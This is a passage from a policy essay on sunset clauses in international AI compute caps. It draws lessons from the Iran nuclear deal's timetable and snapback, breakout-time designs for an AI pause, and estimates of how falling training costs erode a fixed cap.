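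Voters with these views might reward a leader for keeping an equal cap because they wanted safety, or for keeping a two-tier regime because they wanted to protect the American lead. Suppose their punishment for the broken promise was worth 32 units and their reward for the continued limits was worth 40. F would then be −8, the total penalty for stalling would fall from 20 to 12, and the leader would be more tempted to stall than if voters had ignored the issue.

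The polls are inconclusive because people who favor safety rules in general may feel differently about breaking an agreement that also restrains China, and may care less about AI than about prices or jobs when they vote. A leader could announce at signing what the country would lose by stalling, such as a bond or access to foreign markets. Voters would then have their own reason to want the promise kept.

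Companies' interests are clearer, but they depend on the company and on how the restriction is designed. Under a two-tier regime, exempt developers may lobby to keep the limits, while chipmakers, which lose sales, have reason to lobby against them. American chip controls have already divided companies this way, with Anthropic arguing for tighter controls on China and Nvidia for looser ones. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

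That decision loosened a restriction without any sunset, because a powerful company wanted to sell. But a chipmaker's help is unreliable. A chipmaker has little reason to spend money on opening another market if customers at home will buy every chip it can produce. One that profits from selling older chips abroad may be satisfied with a partial relaxation.

Under an equal cap, even the leading developers may be divided, depending on whether each expects to win a resumed race. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. A campaign fund that opposes strict AI regulation launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

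These sums are small compared with what a delay could be worth. If OpenAI and Anthropic gained $27 billion from each extra year, as in the earlier estimate, $100 million of lobbying would pay for itself by raising the chance of a one-year delay by 0.4 percentage points. The matched duties could redirect some of this lobbying toward supporting the sunset, because companies would stand to lose patents and public contracts abroad. Companies would support it only if those losses exceeded their gain from delay, so negotiators would have to estimate both when choosing the duties.

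## The Iran nuclear deal as a test of dated promises

The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear program, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), combined several of these devices. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment for fixed periods. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in stages. Iran was in much the same position as a restricted state, because almost every date in the deal was set for either ending a sanction or giving Iran more freedom to enrich.

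Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent. Negotiators judged the limits largely by breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *NUCLEAR AGREEMENT*, a history by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts Iran's breakout time at about two months before the deal and at least a year under it.

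### The timetable and the snapback

The schedule for the later steps in sanctions relief ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. Iran's nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so its 15-year commitments would have expired on 16 January 2031, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

| Date | What was due to end | What happened |
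|---|---|---|
| January 2016 (Implementation Day) | Most nuclear-related sanctions | They ended, but the United States restored its own in 2018 |
| October 2020 | The UN arms embargo | It ended |
| October 2023 (Transition Day) | UN missile restrictions and the remaining EU nuclear sanctions | The UN restrictions ended, but the EU and Britain kept their own |
| October 2025 (Termination Day) | All remaining UN measures | The old UN sanctions had returned three weeks earlier, though Iran, Russia and China deny it |
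| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 basic centrifuges | Iran had abandoned it years earlier |
| January 2031 | The limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and a 300-kilogram stockpile | Iran had abandoned them years earlier |

Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The agency could bring the date forward but could not delay it by withholding the finding. An AI agreement could copy this rule, so that passing a safety test might end the cap early but a disputed test would not prolong it. Leaders worried about safety would object that the cap could then end while the danger remained.

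The Iran negotiators addressed that worry with a separate rule known as the snapback. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.

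A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, and Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Both had accepted this reverse veto when they voted for Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

The snapback would also cancel Termination Day, so a complaint from one government could turn a restriction with an end date into one that continued by default. But if no government used the snapback before Termination Day, the power to use it would expire more than five years before the limits on Iran's stockpile.

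### The deal breaks down

President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018, before any promised date had been missed and while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept the main limits. One of his complaints was that those limits would expire, and in his speech announcing the withdrawal he called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". His withdrawal shows that a leader who dislikes a promised sunset can break the promise before the date arrives.

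The deal had made it easy for the United States to leave. Under its implementation plan, the United States would waive its sanctions laws in 2016 and not seek to repeal or amend them until Transition Day, so Trump needed no new law to restore the sanctions. The EU kept its own sanctions lifted, but the American sanctions also penalized foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European companies left Iran.

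Iran waited exactly a year before it began to reduce its compliance. In a letter marking Termination Day, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) called the steps "phased, proportionate, and reversible remedial measures". In July 2019, Iran exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It resumed enrichment at its Fordow site that November, stopped observing the limits on centrifuge numbers in January 2020 and reached 60 percent enrichment in April 2021.

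Meanwhile, the first dated UN restriction, the arms embargo, was due to end in October 2020. That August, the United States asked the Security Council to extend it indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against the extension, and the other 11 members abstained. The United States then tried to use the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most members answered that it had left the deal, and the Council's president took no further action. The embargo ended on schedule. Iran's letter says the Council "confirmed" that the United States had no right to use the snapback, but the Council never voted on that question.

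The Europeans had a stronger claim to be participants. In September 2023, Britain, France and Germany announced that they would keep their nuclear proliferation measures and their arms and missile embargoes after Transition Day. The UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023) gave Iran's "consistent and severe non-compliance" since 2019 as the reason and said its enriched uranium stockpile was more than 18 times the permitted size. The three governments called their decision "fully compliant" with the deal and offered to reverse it if Iran returned to its commitments. The EU also kept its measures but did not restore the sanctions it had lifted in 2016.

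Iran called the decision illegal. The dispute was largely about a clause that allowed a participant to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part" if its complaint of significant non-performance remained unresolved. Iran also cited its recorded statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop. It argued that its steps since 2019 were lawful responses to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it, and so couldn't justify European restrictions. The Europeans answered that they had kept their promises, had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and could respond to Iran's breaches.

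Each position was internally consistent. The deal's three-member advisory board could only give non-binding opinions, so nobody could settle who had broken the bargain first. The Europeans may also have had a reason that their statement didn't mention, even if Iran's nuclear breaches were enough to justify the decision. Russia was using Iranian drones in Ukraine and would have found it easier to buy more Iranian weapons if the embargoes had lapsed.

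### The snapback in 2025

On 28 August 2025, the three European governments notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the deal. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The Europeans offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

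On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favor, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. But Russia and China wanted an extension that would keep the whole arrangement in place while talks continued, and that still seemed possible.

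A week later, Russia and China proposed moving Termination Day to 18 April 2026. They argued that Iran had shown good faith by signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or explained where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the proposal failed, with the members again split 4–9–2. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, which was already 28 September in Europe. The Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement* says that the EU restored the sanctions it had lifted the next day.

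Russia insisted that there had been no snapback. In a joint letter on Termination Day, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian representatives argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not completed the dispute procedure (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*). On this reading, every remaining UN measure expired on the promised date.

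Britain replied at the September meeting that the resolution required only a notification. The text of Resolution 2231 supports that reading, because its snapback clause depends only on what the notifying state "believes" and merely encourages participants to use the dispute procedure. The JCPOA gives the other side some support, because it sends complaints through that procedure first and calls for a state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust it. The drafters could have avoided this argument by putting the same requirements in both texts.

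The sanctions may be legally back, but the Council has struggled to enforce them. In March 2026, the United States complained that Russia and China were blocking the sanctions committee, including the appointment of its chair (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). In September, the two countries vetoed a one-year extension for a panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved its members (Gulf News, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal*). That same month, the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). By October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for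 new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

The dispute also makes it harder to offer Iran relief. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end more than three months of war and begin 60 days of negotiations. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on the divided Security Council. By September, Gulf News was again describing the war as ongoing.

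### How the devices performed

The fixed expiry date worked best when the leader needed the UN Security Council's help to change it. The arms embargo lapsed in 2020 because only one other Council member voted with the United States to extend it. The Council's missile restrictions also expired in 2023, but the Europeans could keep similar restrictions because their own laws did not depend on a Council vote. An AI agreement would need to specify which breaches, if any, would let a leader keep its national chip controls past the sunset.

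The IAEA's findings took effect quickly when the parties had agreed beforehand what would follow. On 16 January 2016, the agency confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and most sanctions ended that day. But the agency had a mandate only to check Iran's performance, and could not certify that Iran was receiving the promised economic benefits or decide whether the American withdrawal excused Iran's later steps. The independent body in an AI agreement should therefore inspect the leaders' performance too, and rule on which side broke the agreement first.

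The snapback worked as its drafters intended, because Russia and China could not veto it. However, it would be a poor model for making a sunset credible. A participant could start the process without an independent finding of breach, and a permanent member could then ensure that it succeeded. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, a leader could cancel the sunset just before it took effect, so q in the stalling condition would be close to 1. A safer rule would let the cap return only if the independent body found a serious breach and a majority of the restricted states agreed.

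The snapback's end date put pressure on the Europeans to use it. After Termination Day, they could not have restored the sanctions without Russian and Chinese consent, even though Iran still had its uranium. A rule that extended the power for a few months while inspectors regained access might have given both sides more time. But an unlimited right to extend it would have made Termination Day meaningless.

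Reciprocity penalized the American withdrawal, but much of the penalty fell on governments that had stayed in the deal. Iran responded by relaxing its nuclear limits, which gave the Europeans a genuine safety reason to keep their measures. By 2023, they also had less cooperation left to lose, so in the stalling condition S had risen and R had fallen. This supports responding to leaders' missed deliveries by suspending tax exemptions or patents instead of weakening safety rules. Iran had few such commercial duties to suspend, because the deal mainly required it to limit its nuclear program.

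Iran's steps were also less reversible than it claimed. It could dilute or export uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges. Similarly, a restricted state that responded to a missed AI sunset by training models above the cap would keep the experience even if it later deleted the models.

### Why AI is different

The United States left the deal before the first of the later dates, and Iran was in breach by the time they arrived, so none of them tested whether the powers would keep their promises to a compliant Iran. If Iran had kept to its limits, the Europeans might have ended every measure on time, or they might have found another reason to delay. The deal is therefore better evidence of how a dated promise breaks down after one side leaves than of how leaders behave when everyone has complied.

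Western governments also had little commercial reason to keep Iran restricted. Their companies lost sales because of the sanctions, whereas the leading AI companies could profit from a continued cap on their rivals. A leader's private gain, G, might therefore be much larger in an AI agreement. But it would be harder to keep a cap on many states because one of them breached it than to keep restrictions aimed at Iran alone. Iran had also concealed nuclear sites from inspectors before the deal, so the other powers had a particular reason to distrust it.

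The Security Council already had authority to impose binding sanctions on every UN member. Nobody has comparable authority over AI development, and a new agreement that relied on the Council would give both the United States and China a veto. Resolution 2231 itself states that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for other states or for international law.

### A breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026 would nonetheless apply the deal's breakout-time design to an AI pause. The pause would aim in particular to keep AI systems from becoming able to develop their successors without human help (full recursive self-improvement) or to help people carry out biological attacks. The limits would be strict enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to reach either ability, starting from the AI it was allowed to have.

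This approach is attractive because it treats permitted models and available computing power as parts of one problem. A country with weaker models but more chips may be as close to danger as one with better models. Negotiators could offer states different combinations of models and chips, as long as each left the same breakout time.

The Iran deal could express this idea as a number of centrifuges. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes very roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. One of Iran's basic centrifuges does a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year. The stockpile limit also mattered, because partly enriched uranium needs less further work.

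No calculation for AI is equally reliable, and AI progress may accelerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous ability is at level 100. A team would advance by 10 points a year between levels 60 and 80, then by 20 a year as AI did more of the research. A cap at 60 would leave the team three years from dangerous ability, but one at 80 would leave it only a year away. If better algorithms made all progress 50 percent faster, the parties would have to lower the cap from 60 to about 45 to restore the three years, assuming that progress below 60 was as fast as between 60 and 80.

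The proposal allows for such reductions and leaves open destroying the weights of some existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This could help restricted states by reducing the advantage leaders would keep under an equal cap, but it would also make leaders less likely to sign. The bigger problem for restricted states is that a breakout target sets when to tighten the limits but includes no promise to end them.

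Uncertainty in the estimates would help a leader that wanted delay. The proposal's author would rather aim for a breakout time of three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. This is a sensible precaution, but both examples assume that the estimate could be three times too high. A leader could require an estimated breakout time of three years to be sure of one, then demand an even larger margin because the estimate was disputed. The parties would have to agree on the method and the margin when they signed, and have an independent body apply them.

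A sunset could instead reduce the required breakout time as inspections improved. In the example, if inspectors showed in trials that they could detect and stop a violation within a year, the cap could rise from 60 to 80. The treaty could also shorten the required time on fixed dates. The Iran deal did this in effect by allowing more advanced centrifuges in its later years, and President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero after about 13 years. Critics used this against the deal, and it was part of Trump's case against the sunsets. The proposal attributes the deal's collapse mostly to political causes unrelated to the breakout design, but the planned end of the one-year margin was one of the political causes.

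A breakout time is useful only if governments respond before it runs out. The Iran deal was fast enough on paper, normally allowing 65 days in total, 35 for the dispute procedure and 30 for the snapback. But the Europeans started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and sanctions did not return until September 2025, partly because the Europeans spent much of that time trying to revive the deal through talks. If governments took as long to respond to an AI violation, even a three-year breakout time would run out before they acted.

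## Whether the spread of AI capability overtakes the promise

A cap on frontier AI can fail without anyone breaking it, because the abilities it restricts may become cheap while it is in force. Restricted states would then get those abilities at about the same time whether or not the leaders kept their promise, so the sunset might hardly be worth bargaining over. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could then probably no longer control AI by controlling computing power.

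### Four channels

Capability diffusion is the spread of a given level of AI ability to more actors. It happens partly through better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same compute. A restricted state can therefore train better models each year while complying with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Barnett rates such progress as almost impossible to reverse.

More chips make it easier to break the cap in secret, though they don't change what a training run at the cap can achieve. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Most of it is in a few large data centers, which inspectors can find, but a small share of a much larger total could still be enough for a forbidden run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing while everyone complies with a pause, so the later a secret project starts,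 the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. Suppose the chips a state could hide at the start of a pause would need 24 months to repeat the leaders' best training run. If the number it could hide tripled every year, a project that began two years later would need less than three months.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, called open-weight release, the model's abilities can spread almost immediately. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. A single developer outside the agreement could release such a model.

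The remaining channel is copying, either by stealing weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

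### How fast a fixed cap erodes

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP can match one that would have needed C × rᵗ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of r = 3. At that rate, five years of progress multiply the cap's effective size by 243, so a run of 10^24 FLOP can match one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

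That would be close to the scale of today's best models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months. The true figure is probably higher, since newer chips are faster.

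Researchers disagree widely about r. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimated faster gains than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed.

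| Yearly factor (r) | What a 10^24 FLOP run matches after five years | Years until it matches a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 3.1 × 10^32 | 1.6 |

The estimates Ho collected run from about 1.1 to 300 a year, a range too wide for negotiators to plan around. Ho explains that developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and that tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. One critic has argued that the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers could be up to nine times too high.

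The larger figures probably overstate what would happen under a cap. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, including data produced by stronger models.

Some of the gain also appears only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at small scales. Ho reports that in one of their comparisons, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped about five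 orders of magnitude short of that. A developer already at the cap would lose this source of progress because it could not make its runs larger, while a state still training at 10^22 FLOP would keep it until it reached the cap.

Slower erosion could also make small clusters dangerous. The MIRI draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and these chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency tripled every year, after five years that would match a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of signing, or 12 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The draft would require approval for such a run, but inspectors might never find one that went ahead without it.

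### Why catching up is easier than leading

A developer that is catching up knows its goal is achievable, can read about methods that worked for others, and can train on the outputs of existing models. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. Estimates of how fast developers catch up are therefore usually higher than estimates of how fast new methods advance the frontier.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each of several levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line implied a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by judgment implied 60. Taking other work into account, MIRI expects a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A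 commenter on the post considers the measured figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agrees that a factor of 3 is too low.

Prices also fall quickly, though better algorithms explain only part of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. As quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the same research attributes about a factor of 3 to algorithms after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

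ChinaTalk cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Leading Chinese developers have released many of their best models with open weights, so this is also roughly how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

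A restricted state would not necessarily be seven months behind under a cap, partly because followers depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If the leaders kept their new models to themselves, their rivals would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects delays in releasing American models to preserve or even widen the American lead.

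The other reason is that Chinese developers could keep increasing their compute during the years Epoch measured. A state held at 10^24 FLOP would have to rely on efficiency gains alone, and if efficiency tripled every year, it would take 5.7 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a two-tier regime, the leaders would also keep improving their models while others caught up, which an equal cap would largely prevent.

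### Whether a pause could outlast the erosion

If the MIRI draft's limits on algorithm research cut the yearly factor of algorithmic progress from 3 to 1.3, five years of progress would multiply the cap's effective size by less than 4 instead of 243. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks it helps that relatively few people can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret program without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to states that refuse inspections, and restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

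In 2025, MIRI's Barnett and colleagues suggested that a worldwide halt to AI chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on algorithms. But Barnett now says a pause of more than a few months would probably need some of these restrictions.

More than two dozen researchers made a related proposal in a working paper in early October 2026, according to Nautilus. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training, and could be built to run only approved models. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday think this could stop frontier training for about ten years if the United States and China both wanted to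 pause and could each verify that the other was doing so.

They argue mainly that a government can hide a few computers but would have trouble hiding 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. Companies also leave extensive records when they buy the chips and deduct the cost from their taxes. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, as Mint acknowledges. If they become 3 times as efficient each year, a training run that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 8.5 × 10^21 after ten years, which one H100 could finish in roughly eight months. If they become only 1.6 times as efficient each year, the same run would still need about 360 H100s for a year, more than 20 times as many as the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. A decade is therefore plausible if a pause greatly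 slows algorithmic progress or governments remove nearly all the old chips, but hard to believe otherwise.

A hardwired pause would also make the sunset harder to carry out. An ordinary cap ends once states are free to start larger runs, but after a hardwired pause they would first need chips that nobody had made for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited an estimate that another new kind of chip would take four years after development to become widespread. If training chips took as long, production would have to resume in year six for a ten-year pause to end on time. A leader could then stall by delaying the order to the factories, four years before it formally broke any promise.

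Restricted states should therefore ask for a date when production resumes as well as a date when the cap ends. Mint suggests international "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Researchers from restricted states who were given places there could gain experience during the wait, though a few shared machines would not supply a national industry afterwards.

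### What diffusion does to the bargain

The spread of AI capability can make a leader more willing to keep its promise. In the running example, stalling has an even chance of success and loses the leader 20 units of cooperation. Suppose the leader's private gain from delay, G, starts at 100 and shrinks by a fifth each year as other states catch up. By the sunset date in year five, G is about 33, so the expected gain from stalling is about 16. That is less than the 20 units the leader would lose, so it lifts the limits. The leader also has more cooperation to lose as capability spreads, because cheaper training makes secret violations harder to detect and voluntary compliance more valuable.

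But the same change may frighten the leader. Suppose it believes that the safety benefit of waiting longer, S, is now 50 because many more actors could build dangerous systems. Stalling is then worth about 41, so the leader keeps the cap. That fear could be sincere, and it could also lead to tighter limits long before the sunset. If efficiency tripled each year, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep the permitted capability constant. One H100 can perform that much computation in about four months, so inspectors might have to track individual chips.

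A restricted state that had been promised an increase to 10^25 FLOP in year four would instead face technical arguments for a cap of about 1.2 × 10^22, roughly 800 times lower. The agreement could let the cap fall but keep the end date fixed, so that new evidence about what is dangerous now would not change how long states must wait. The leaders might still argue in year five that a technology requiring such a low cap could hardly be safe without any limits.

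Unused chips create another reason for delay, because developers could stockpile them under a cap and race when it ends, which might be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its compute keeps growing and then catches up quickly. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.20 afterwards. Pauses that start after about month 13 increase the total risk. The benefit of an early pause could also disappear if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of development.

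Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, comes unusually close to a promised sunset. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would sign an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The compute left unused over those five years could make the restart the most dangerous moment of the plan, which would give either government a defensible reason to postpone it. Raising the cap in stages, or limiting data center construction during the pause, would weaken that reason.

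Diffusion can also reward states that never signed. In the running example, a reliable promise leaves a restricted state 30 better off than if it had refused. Suppose a similar state outside the agreement uses cheaper methods to start its own AI industry two years earlier, and takes business that would have brought the restricted state 35. The restricted state is then 5 worse off than if it had refused, even though the leaders lifted the limits on time. None of the devices aimed at the leaders would solve this. The agreement would need wide membership, or a rule that relaxes the cap early for compliant states when the independent body finds that an outsider has exceeded it. Relaxing the cap early would spread the danger further, so leaders would probably prefer to put pressure on the outsider.

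### Reaching the old frontier

A state that only wants to use AI may lose interest in the sunset once a cheap or open model does what it needs. A model released from escrow might have the same effect. For a state that wants to compete, diffusion is a poor substitute for a sunset, because the leaders may have developed more capable systems by the time the older capability becomes cheap.

In a hypothetical two-tier regime, restricted states may train with up to 10^24 FLOP, while the leaders start with runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and triple their compute every year. Everyone's algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. After five years, a restricted state can train a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, about half of what the leaders used then. But the leaders' compute advantage has grown from 500 times to about 120,000 times, so the restricted state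 has fallen much further behind despite its progress.

Ho and colleagues offer a way to express such a gap in terms of ability. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α reflects how much the test's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

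If that rate continued through a five-year wait, the frontier would rise by about 2.75. A restricted state that reached, on the sunset date, the level the leaders had at the start would still trail them by more than two and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. One number cannot capture everything a model can do, and the trend may not last, but the gap would have to be far smaller before the state could reasonably be said to have caught up.

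Under an equal cap, the same spread of methods would do more for restricted states. The leaders could keep using their old models but could not train with more compute than anyone else, so their advantage would shrink as more efficient new models caught up with the old ones. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would match the leaders' 5 × 10^26 FLOP model after 5.7 years. After that, better algorithms would advance the frontier for every state that had them, and the cap would no longer protect the lead the incumbents had when they signed. The incumbents might then want the cap lifted so that they could use their larger stocks of chips, while some restricted states might prefer to keep it.
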